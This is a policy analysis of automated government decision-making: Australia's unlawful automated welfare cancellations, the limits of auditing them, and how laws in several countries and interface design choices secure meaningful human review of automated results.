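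The software did not change. A Services Australia officer considered the excuse and, if it wasn't good enough, recorded a failure. The system then cancelled the payment immediately. The process had no step for answering the second question, and officers didn't consider it on their own initiative. A person therefore took part in each decision, but considered only what the old law required.

| Date | What happened |
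|---|---|
| 23 April 2021 | Services Australia asks DEWR what removing "must" will change |
| 27 May 2021 | The government introduces the bill |
| 8 April 2022 | "May" becomes law |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers, advising DEWR on a different issue, notice the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's secretary pauses the cancellations |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR first briefs the Ombudsman's office |
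| 26 February 2025 | The secretary tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected |

DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice after the lawyers raised the issue, and almost ten months to stop the cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused them in September 2023, when there was only a risk that they were unlawful. By March 2024, however, the department knew enough to pause them. It carried on, which in the Ombudsman's view put the risk on job seekers instead of on the department.

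In September 2024 DEWR paused another type of cancellation, for people who don't get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. The system still cancelled 45 more people's payments after the pause.

### Two teams with half the facts each

DEWR's policy staff knew that the system cancelled payments automatically, and its lawyers knew that the word "may" in legislation creates a choice. Anyone who knew both facts could have seen that automatic cancellation left no room for that choice, but each team assumed that the other already knew both.

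The policy team told the Ombudsman that it thought the lawyers understood how the process worked, including the automation. The legal team thought the policy team understood what the amendment's new wording meant. It said the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions". The lawyers had not considered how the amendment would affect the automated cancellations.

Both teams also had reason not to look closely, since the amendment was meant to bring the law into line with existing practice, such as quickly restoring a payment when an excuse came in late. According to the notes on the bill, processes would not need to change. But the law depends on the words Parliament enacted, not on what the department intended, and those words gave officials a broad discretion.

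Services Australia nearly caught this. Its staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes rather than change them, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again, and the agency could not produce any record of its own analysis.

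This is a good example of unwitting opacity. It also suggests an audit that takes less work than reading case files. In 2023, an auditor could have asked both agencies for their analysis of how the 2022 amendment affected the software, and reported their failure to produce one as a finding.

### What the quality checks compared

DEWR reviewed demerits and compliance histories, trained providers and tested each software release. The software tests compared the code with the department's "business rules", its own statement of what the system should do. The Ombudsman could not be satisfied that anyone had compared the system with the Act.

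Services Australia's quality checks were supposed to test whether legislation supported each decision, but the Ombudsman thought they would have been unlikely to catch the error because the agency assumed that the automated step was lawful. Another team investigated cases in which a customer had come to serious harm, but it looked for poor administration, and these cancellations seemed to follow the correct procedure.

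DEWR's checks did catch some errors. In July 2023 its assurance work found wrong penalties caused by two faults that had kept people in the penalty zone too long. Those faults affected 1,165 people. In February 2024 regular checks found another fault, introduced by the repairs to the first two, that affected 73 people. In these cases the system had departed from what the department thought it should do. The checks missed the "may" error because the system was doing exactly what the department expected, and it was outside lawyers who noticed it.

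Even the errors that staff could see took a long time to fix. DEWR's IT staff identified the first of those faults in April 2020, but the repair was released in August and September 2023.

### What a sample of 300 files can show

Auditors seldom read every file. Suppose 1% of an agency's decisions contain an error, scattered at random, and an auditor checks 300 decisions. The chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one error.

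This assumes that the auditor recognises an error on seeing it. Let *p* be the share of files with an error, *d* the chance that the auditor recognises an error in a file that has one, and *n* the number of files. If the files are independent, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)^*n*

| Kind of error | Share of files (*p*) | Chance of recognising it (*d*) | Chance of finding one in 300 files |
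|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips that anyone can see | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| Random slips that are hard to spot | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| A rule that fails only in a rare situation | 0.1% | 100% | 26% |
| A wrong rule that the checklist repeats | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A larger sample helps with the first three but not the last, because there no file has any chance of revealing the error. For the rare situation, checking about 3,000 files would bring the chance of finding the error back to 95%.

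The unlawful cancellations belong in the bottom row. An auditor using a checklist based on the old process would check whether the person had persistently failed, whether an officer had considered the excuse, and whether the system had applied the right penalty. A file could pass all three checks. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 random files can normally say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Here that conclusion would have been wrong, despite correct arithmetic, because every cancellation skipped a step that the law required and the checklist did not cover.

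If the checklist had come from the amended Act, it would have included a fourth question: where did someone decide that cancellation was appropriate? The auditor would then have found the problem in the first file, without needing a bigger sample.

Even a checklist drawn straight from the statute can't reveal a fact that nobody recorded, such as the departure of Mrs Hale's daughter.

### Why Deloitte could give no assurance

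DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the whole framework between December 2024 and June 2025. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) concludes that "assurance cannot be provided" about the system's decisions, the business rules or the arrangements for overseeing them.

The central problem was traceability, as Deloitte found no documented path from the statute through the policy and business rules to the code. Programmers had repeatedly written fixes directly into the software instead of changing its rules engine, which left thousands of lines of duplicated or conflicting code. Because there was no full register of the design, each change required a manual search of several databases. Deloitte also found no evidence that the software had ever allowed officials to exercise discretion.

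Deloitte also disagreed with DEWR about what had caused earlier incidents. DEWR had called three of them IT defects. Deloitte attributed two of these to the system's designers, who had translated the policy badly in 2018, and said the code had run as they intended. This made Deloitte more confident that the system would run as programmed, but less confident that the programming reflected the policy.

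Deloitte wrote that these weaknesses limited DEWR's ability to justify individual decisions to the Ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. Even if a system keeps extensive data about each job seeker, the agency may be unable to show why the law permitted a particular penalty.

Deloitte's review should be read with some caution because it was advisory work, not an audit under Australian auditing standards, and it offered no view on whether individual decisions were legally valid. Paoli (2025) also reports that Deloitte agreed to a partial refund because its report, which cost about US$290,000, contained alleged AI-generated errors, including references to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In correspondence about the judgment, DEWR pointed out that Deloitte had cited paragraphs that the court order did not contain, and asked it to check every reference.

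Deloitte said its corrections did not affect the findings. That is probably true of the main ones, though it is better not to rely on the word of the firm that made the mistakes. The Ombudsman used the agencies' answers and documents to reach similar conclusions about the missing discretion and weak controls, and DEWR accepted them. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the final report still needed another round of corrections in February 2026.

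### Reconstructing a decision that nobody made

An agency can recalculate an incorrect payment, but it is much harder to correct a failure to exercise discretion. In 2025 DEWR had to work out what an official would have decided about a job seeker in 2022, for example, if the official had considered whether to exercise the discretion. The old files contained no reasoning on this point because nobody had considered it.

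The department chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second report on the case, gives the results up to 1 December that year. DEWR had recommended immediate compensation totalling $936,124.80 in 651 cases, and 604 people had received $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each.

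Those 651 cases are roughly two-thirds of the total, so by the department's own test, the missing step would have changed the outcome for most people.

The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. Agencies had made the error, yet people who disagreed with the outcome had to find evidence from up to three years earlier. DEWR's first letter didn't give the date of the cancellation or the reasons for it, and its final letter to successful claimants didn't include the amount they would get. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, a Services Australia letter still warned that another failure could lead to cancellation.

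First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but on average only 16% of people using the employment services. Of those affected, 24% had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness, which an official might have taken into account.

The records made by people were poor too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman watched Services Australia interviews and found that background information from providers was often minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61% of decisions that a job seeker was not capable of meeting their obligations rested on "newly disclosed information". Some of that information may have been new, but in other cases the job seeker may have already told a provider who didn't write it down. An auditor who relied on the provider's notes could not tell these cases apart.

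DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*, 2025). The government also announced $44 million, mostly for human decision-makers who would consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling their payment over unmet obligations (The Point, 2026).

The cancellations that began the affair are still on hold, but on 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted cancellations for people who don't reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for people who refuse work. It expects to resume using the remaining powers in early 2027. The secretary had promised in DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that each power would resume only when both the decision-making and the IT followed the law.

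In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objects that DEWR has not adequately shown how its new processes prevent unlawful decisions. It says the restarted powers had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year before the pause, compared with the 985 cancellations the Ombudsman examined. The objection is fair as far as audit readiness goes. The department may well have repaired the process, but outsiders cannot check whether the secretary is right to be satisfied with it.

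### What national audit offices have found

National audit offices usually examine how an agency controls its tools, and less often whether each person got the right decision. In 2020 the Swedish National Audit Office examined three automated processes: parental benefit, learner driver permits and the annual taxation of individuals. It concluded that automation had made the work more efficient and, in some respects, improved legal certainty, but that the agencies did too little to control and follow up the results.

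The Netherlands Court of Audit set a pass mark in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It tested simple and complex tools against requirements on governance, data and models, privacy and IT security. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Failures among the other six included weak control over outside suppliers and a lack of checks for bias. A tool can fail such an audit because too many people have access to it, even if all its decisions are right, and it can pass even if one of its rules is unfair to some people.

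The same office's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) was a survey, so its figures depend on what agencies knew and chose to report, and auditors can't sample decisions from a system that nobody has listed. Seventy organisations listed 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these were in the public register of algorithms, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half.

In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported that 74% of the 43 AI models in use at the country's tax office had no completed data ethics assessment, although the tax office's own policy required one. An audit can easily find that an agency broke its own rule, but that finding is of little help in estimating how many taxpayers got a wrong result.

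### Whether binding results make audits worse

Socio-technical theory led to the prediction that audits comparing records with an agency's rules will miss more wrong decisions where the tool's result is binding. The Australian case strongly supports one part of this prediction, that such audits miss wrong decisions. The agencies made 985 unlawful decisions, and their routine checks missed them because the records matched the rules.

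The case gives less support to the claim that the error happened because staff could not override the system. Officers' instructions still reflected the old law, so they might not have stopped the cancellation even if they had been able to. A paper-based office with the same instructions could have made the same mistake, and an auditor using the same checklist would have missed it too.

The automation may have made the error harder to see. If officers had cancelled payments by hand, some would probably have excused the person who turned up in the afternoon, and an auditor who saw similar cases end differently might have asked why. The software treated everyone the same, so no file stood out. This is plausible, but no study seems to have compared audits of binding tools with audits of similar tools that staff can override. The national audits don't separate their results that way either.

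The same uniformity made the people affected easier to find once somebody knew what to look for. DEWR could identify them because the system had recorded every cancellation and treated them all the same way. If hundreds of officers had each ignored the discretion in some cases and applied it in others, someone would have had to read the files one by one. Robodebt's averaging left similar records, which later helped the government work out whom to repay.

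Automation can improve an agency's records in other ways. A points table lets an auditor redo Mrs Hale's sum exactly, which nobody could do with an official's general impression. The Dutch research on expert systems found better legal decisions where the software covered the whole decision, and the providers' thin notes show that people sometimes write down little when software leaves the record to them. So the prediction holds best for errors in the rules and for facts that have no field on the form. For arithmetic slips or missing steps that the rules require, a binding tool with good logs may well be easier to audit than the staff it replaced.

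## What the law requires of human involvement

Australia's automated cancellations of job seekers' payments were unlawful because the law used the word "may", which gave officials a choice, and the software cancelled payments without an official making that choice. That wording came from ordinary welfare law, but many governments also have rules written specifically for automation.

Some of these rules protect the official's judgement, by reserving certain decisions for a person or ensuring that a person can change the tool's result. Others protect only the citizen, through notice, reasons and appeals, so Mrs Hale could have all of those rights even though her delegate can't enter level 4.

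### Bans on automating discretion

Germany has one of the clearest bans on fully automated decisions. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an agency may fully automate a decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether the facts meet a loose standard, such as reliability. Online car registration can meet both conditions, but a decision on whether someone's circumstances "warrant" more help could not.

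The ban is narrower than it first appears, because tax and social benefits have their own codes. Under the social code, an agency may fully automate a decision unless something about the case calls for an official. This test is less strict, but the agency must also consider relevant facts that the applicant reports and the automatic procedure would miss. The tax code provides a similar safeguard through a designated free-text field on the tax return. If the taxpayer writes in it, the case goes to an official. With a field like that, someone would have had to read about Mrs Hale's daughter. By contrast, the notes that Australia's aged care assessors type have no effect on the level.

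Section 35a also applies only to full automation. It does not apply if an official is involved, even if she just clicks "accept" on every proposed result. A German court can still set aside a decision in which an official failed to use her discretion, but it first has to establish that she accepted the result without considering it.

Under Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it has concluded in advance that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People must write the decision rules beforehand, which in effect excludes learned models. The authority must tell the person affected that the decision was automated. That person must generally be able to ask for a free review, and the decision on that review may not be automated.

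The Finnish constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts, but automation had left it unclear which official was answerable. An authority must now take a formal decision before it puts an automated process into use, and must document who is responsible for the process. If Mrs Hale's case were in Finland, her tribunal could find out from the file who was responsible for the score of two points for cooking.

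Germany and Finland protect officials' judgement only where the legislature has left room for it. Dutch traffic law removed the prosecutor's discretion over speeding fines, and a German or Finnish parliament could likewise remove officials' discretion over a benefit, which agencies could then lawfully automate. There seems to be no systematic study of whether agencies comply with the law. In Finland, the authority decides which matters need individual consideration, and a court may never examine that judgement if nobody challenges a decision.

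### Rights against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The article covers both coded rules and learned models that use personal data.

There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that EU or national law authorises. In the first two cases, the person has at least the right to demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Public agencies mostly rely on the third. The authorising law must then contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the legislature has some freedom to choose them. A parliament could therefore authorise a tool that makes binding decisions about home care and leave human judgement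 to the appeal stage.

European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result. By that test, a delegate who cannot change level 3 adds no human involvement, even though her name is on the letter.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that the bank had made the decision. Accepting that argument would have left a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing.

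The same reasoning could apply to public tools that only make recommendations. Polish job counsellors hardly ever changed the profiles their software proposed, so a court might well have treated the profile as the decision. Within weeks of the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied its test to the national employment service's algorithm. It sent the case back to establish how far counsellors relied on the result, so override rates can become evidence in court.

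An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may meet this requirement, but handing over a complex formula does not. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

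Mrs Hale might learn, for example, that one more "needs help" answer would have put her on level 4. That would help her appeal, but assessors would also learn which answer to adjust.

Both rulings strengthen the citizen's position, but neither requires that the official on the case be able to override the automated result. They also provide little evidence of how well public agencies comply, since both concerned private credit scores and reached the Court only because someone sued. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed.

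The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, allows most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and provides human intervention if they ask for it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. For these decisions, Mrs Hale's agency would need either her explicit consent or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest.

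The UK Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This test previously came from guidance and is now law, but ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The Home Office immigration tool, whose recommendations officials could accept with a click, would be a good test case.

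### Canada's duties by level of impact

Other governments put duties on the agency instead of relying on citizens to complain. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. It covers both coded rules and learned models, whether they assist an official or replace one. Before using a tool, the agency must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which adds up weighted scores and assigns the tool one of four impact levels.

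| Level | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person |

The Directive protects officials' judgement most at levels III and IV. But the agency fills in the questionnaire itself, so its answers help determine whether a person has to decide.

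Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied the assessment of a learned model that helps process applications for Canadian visitor visas. The immigration department's answers put the model at level II, which requires peer review, basic bias testing and a human override, among other measures. The model automatically finds some applicants eligible and sorts applications into tiers by complexity. Only officers can refuse an application, and they still check the admissibility of applicants the model has found eligible.

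Officers are not told the triage rules or the model's result for an application. This is an unusual way to protect their judgement, since they can't defer to a score they haven't seen. The protection is incomplete, because an officer who has to decide on someone's eligibility may guess that the model did not approve it. But automation bias is much less likely when the model can only approve and officers don't know its reasons than when officials see high scores, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits system.

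Of the paperwork's 65 questions about risk, only nine call for a written explanation. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the model can only approve. It reported bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, but repeatedly noted that many of these materials were not public, so outsiders can't check its claim that it complies. A published peer review by the National Research Council praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency. The reviewers recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

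Das and colleagues also read what applicants wrote on Reddit. One user's friend had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, and an officer refused the transit visa partly because of insufficient funds. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. Another user, who was pregnant, wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that a second refusal would count against them later. Applicants compared refusals to guess what officers wanted.

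These posts show that a well-documented model can be no help to someone trying to understand a refusal. Officers make the refusals, so applicants needed the officer's explanation, which an assessment of the model could not provide. The posts are not evidence that the model caused the refusals, and only about 5% of the 3,227 posts fell into topics specific to visitor visas.

### What Canada's register leaves out

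The visa model at least has a published assessment. In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first federal register of AI systems, which *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed in full. The register lists 409 systems from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems are intended for government employees.

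The register contains much more information about what the tools can do than about who can disagree with them. Entries rarely mention how staff learn to interpret a result or recognise a failure. One border agency tool draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods, but its entry gives almost no detail about how officers review the flags. A reader can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or triggers a mandatory search. Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that summarises visa files for officers, isn't listed by name. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is not AI, which may explain its absence, but the tool is still just as important to applicants.

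Das and colleagues found few completed impact assessments in the register. They also cite a separate count, by the Starling Centre at Western University, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. That figure is worrying, but it doesn't measure compliance, because many government tools translate documents or search case law and make no decision about anyone, so the Directive may not require an assessment of them. A fair test would count the tools that need an assessment and then check how many have one. The register doesn't contain enough information to do this, which is a weakness in a document meant to support accountability.

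The study also cannot show what happens in offices, because it examined only what agencies wrote down. Officers may be well trained and really free to disagree even if nobody recorded it, but an outside examiner would have no way of knowing.

### American and European rules for AI

In the United States, the main federal rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a tool before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the tool, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a written waiver.

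The memorandum leaves agencies to decide what oversight is suitable. An agency could give caseworkers the power to override automated decisions, or it could appoint a separate team to monitor results. Only the override power would help Mrs Hale's delegate. Because the memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, a later administration can also replace it without asking Congress.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to guaranteeing that people can override a system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those used to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to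 assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

Requiring that someone have the authority to override an automated decision protects human judgement, though not necessarily the caseworker's. An agency could give that authority to a small team at headquarters that never meets an applicant. The word "authority" should at least stop the agency from giving the job to a delegate who isn't allowed to change the result.

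There can be no evidence of compliance with the high-risk duties yet, because the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date covers public benefits, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as machinery. As originally passed, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance.

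Both the memorandum and the AI Act exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The AI Act would cover the Dutch childcare benefits model and a learned version of Mrs Hale's tool, but not her points table or schemes like Robodebt or Michigan's fraud system. Learned models create problems that coded rules don't, but a lawmaker who started from the documented cases of harm would be very unlikely to exclude coded rules. Canada's Directive and the GDPR avoid this problem because they define their scope by the decision, whatever kind of software produces it.

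### Treating the computer's decision as the official's

Australian statutes often treat a computer's output as the decision of a named official. The need for such clauses became clearer in 2018, when the Full Federal Court considered a letter from the tax office to a man named Pintarich. An officer had entered details into a template, and the resulting letter appeared to let Pintarich clear his debt by paying a lump sum, without further interest. The tax office later said he still owed the interest. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had not decided to waive it, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making that decision.

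Software doesn't go through that process either. A clause that treats its output as an official's decision gives Mrs Hale something to challenge and someone to name in the appeal. But it doesn't ensure that the official exercises any judgement, since the official may never have seen the decision that the law treats as theirs.

Australian Acts contained 46 such provisions by 2024, according to the government count cited in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to the Senate from the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute. Parliament added them one at a time, often without any safeguards.

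In 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with three conditions for any automated decision-making. People should have a clear path to review, departments should explain the process on their websites in plain language, and agencies should make business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them. The Commission also recommended considering a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias. These measures would not give caseworkers a right to override automated decisions, although publishing the rules would help them see when a result was wrong. The Ombudsman has since found that the aged care tool did not comply with two of the Commission's recommendations.

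The general framework does not exist yet. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024, but Brennan and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that it had published no report or recommendations since. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, require a human override for high-risk uses, create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit systems. Bills from independents rarely become law in Australia without government support.

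From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have a general duty to disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty covers coded rules. It also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by having a delegate sign the decision. But the policy only has to describe the kinds of decisions and information involved, so Mrs Hale could read that her agency uses software to set care levels and still not know how it reached level 3.

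### Automating judgement in Australia's disability scheme

While general reform was still pending, Parliament gave one agency unusually broad powers to automate decisions. The NDIS reform bill passed on 19 August 2026 and became law the next day (NDIS, 2026). The automation provisions were due to start a week later, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026).

The new law lets the CEO of the National Disability Insurance Agency arrange for software to take "administrative action", and treats whatever the software does as the CEO's own act. This power initially covers the payment of claims and the grouping of supports in a person's plan. The agency already processes more than 660,000 claims a day, many with the help of software, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) reasonably argues that people could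 not process that many by hand. The minister can later extend the power to other provisions of the Act, but Parliament can veto the extension.

The dispute is mainly about "evaluative determinations", which are decisions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement, or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is valid. Brennan and colleagues think no earlier Australian law had explicitly authorised software to make such decisions. They argue that discretion exists to prevent the unfair results of applying a rule inflexibly, so automating it defeats its purpose.

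The government's answer is a standard operating procedure instrument, in which the CEO lists circumstances where a judgement must always come out a certain way. Each circumstance must be objective enough for software to detect. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's illustration, circumstances A to D always lead to "yes", E to H always lead to "no", and anything else goes to a person. The software might approve a cheap walking aid that is on an agreed list and fits the recipient's plan.

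This scheme is more careful than critics sometimes suggest, and much of what it automates is hardly discretionary. Whether someone lodged a claim on time is a question of fact, even if the statute requires the CEO to be "satisfied" of it. Cases that fit the list but are unusual in some other way are harder. If circumstance E is present, the answer is "no", and the software doesn't check for reasons to make an exception. Mrs Hale would be in that position if a list ruled out help with meals for any applicant whose relative cooks for her. The refusal would rest on correct facts but wouldn't take into account that her daughter is leaving in May.

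The CEO can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable" and backdate the new one to the day of the original. This is the only CEO power in the Act that the CEO is explicitly banned from delegating. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says the ban keeps responsibility at the most senior level. Brennan and colleagues object that it stops staff from correcting mistakes they can see and sends every request through one office, and that the CEO doesn't have to consider any of the requests. They wanted officers to have the power, or at least for the CEO to be able to delegate it.

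Making one person responsible has some value after Robodebt. But the law gives the power to correct results to a CEO, who can't personally look at even a small fraction of 660,000 claims a day and is therefore the person least likely to notice a wrong result.

Its other safeguards mostly protect participants. They keep their existing rights of review, and where the law already requires a notice, it must now say that a computer took the action. The CEO must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the software does only what the CEO could lawfully do. Failing to take those steps, or to mention the computer, doesn't by itself make the result invalid, because the department wanted to avoid casting doubt on thousands of decisions a day. Courts can still strike down a decision on other grounds. The agency's annual report must also list the kinds of automated results that the CEO found wrong.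 This list will be useful evidence if the CEO has a good way of finding such errors.

A July amendment requires the CEO to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). A week gives a disability organisation little time to analyse a decision tree and object to it. Parliament can veto a minister's choice of which provisions to automate, but not the instrument that contains the decision tree. The department's summary of the Senate's later changes, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none about automation.

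The planned tool for setting people's budgets may fall outside these safeguards. The government left budget-setting off the initial list because the process was still being developed, and it expects software to at least help a human delegate with the calculations. Software that only assists a delegate generally needs no authority under the new provisions. The law could therefore class the tool as assistance even if delegates cannot change the amount it calculates, as the government planned in 2025.

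Appeals might not fill the gap. According to Brennan and colleagues, the department's consultation papers treated the assessment of someone's needs as an input to the plan rather than a decision open to review. Under that approach, the tribunal could order a new assessment but could not change the plan directly. In 2024–25, the agency's original decision changed in 73% of the cases that people took to the tribunal. Appealed cases aren't typical, but the tribunal could lose the power to correct many decisions.

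## Design choices that keep decisions accountable

Parliament chose who may correct automated results in Australia's disability scheme. Any agency that builds a decision tool makes similar but smaller choices, such as what staff see on the screen and who can switch the software off.

Much of the advice on these choices is official guidance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 guide is the most comprehensive, but it contains recommendations rather than test results, and agencies don't have to follow its checklist. Its first edition came out in February 2007, eight years before Robodebt, so good advice evidently isn't enough. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on existing guidelines, scientific literature, a few court decisions and the experience of the regulator's own staff. Researchers have tested some of the choices, but rarely in benefits offices.

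| Design choice | Failure it answers | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change a result | Staff see an error and can't correct it | A randomised trial in child protection; studies of tools in use |
| Similar effort to accept and reject | Staff accept wrong results to save time | Indirect evidence from Poland; experiments on automation bias |
| Explanations for caseworkers | Staff can't tell which results to doubt | Experiments with mixed results |
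| Rules that outsiders can run | Nobody outside can check the calculation | Official advice |
| A trial period | Errors first appear in real decisions | Pilots that led public bodies to stop |
| Tests derived from the statute | Software goes on applying old law | Official advice, and one well-documented failure without them |
| Channels for staff reports | Warnings go nowhere | Official advice, and the experience of Robodebt |
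| An owner who can suspend the tool | A known error continues | Official advice, and one suspension that came late |
| Learning from override logs | Staff correct the same mistake again and again | Official advice on monitoring |

### Four ways to change a result

Suppose Mrs Hale's delegate thinks level 3 is wrong. With a free override, the delegate picks level 4 and the system issues it. If the agency requires recorded reasons, she must first write down why. If it requires a second approver, another official must also agree. With an escalation pathway, she can't change the level but can send the case to a separate reviewer who can.

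| | Free override | Recorded reasons | Second approver | Escalation pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Minutes | Hours or days | Days or weeks |
| Consistency | Depends on each delegate | Better, if someone compares the reasons | Better, if approvers share a standard | Good among the few cases that reach a reviewer |
| Budget control | Weak | Moderate, since the agency can see what it is paying for | Strong | Strongest |
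| Gaming | Favouritism that leaves no trace | Stock phrases | Choosing a lenient approver | Adjusting answers to avoid the queue |
| Who answers | The delegate | The delegate, on the record | Both officials, or in practice neither | The reviewer |

The free override has the strongest evidence, from Grimon and Mills's trial in child protection. But the social workers in that trial decided in teams, so each had to convince colleagues. A delegate working alone could raise the levels of people she likes without anyone knowing.

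If staff record their reasons, an auditor can examine them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends building this step into the software, which should also tell decision-makers expressly that the final decision is a matter for their judgement. Recording reasons takes a few minutes per case, and staff may avoid overrides altogether. Polish job counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile, and they hardly ever changed one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some of their local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes for fear of scrutiny from above. Reasons are also useless if staff paste in "clinical judgement" every time. A good reason states a fact and its source, so that someone else can check it.

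A second approver can work in sequence, seeing the first official's decision and then confirming or challenging it, or in parallel, where neither official sees the other's answer. Working in parallel stops the first official from influencing the second but uses more staff time. Allegheny County used a sequential check, in which a supervisor had to agree, and screeners still overrode the tool fairly often.

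Requiring two signatures can make officials less careful, though, if each relies on the other to check the decision. And if approvers see only overrides, nobody checks the wrong results that staff accept, so approvers should also see some accepted results.

An escalation pathway gives the agency the most control over spending, because the agency decides how many cases its reviewers take. It is also the slowest design, and the reviewer has never met the person affected. Australia's aged care department has chosen this route, while the bill to restore the override has stalled since it passed the Senate (Aged Care Insite, 2026). Escalation serves no purpose if the algorithm still sets the funding afterwards, as in an early version that Liao describes. It can also fail because nobody replies to the request. One remedy is a deadline after which the delegate's proposed funding level takes effect.

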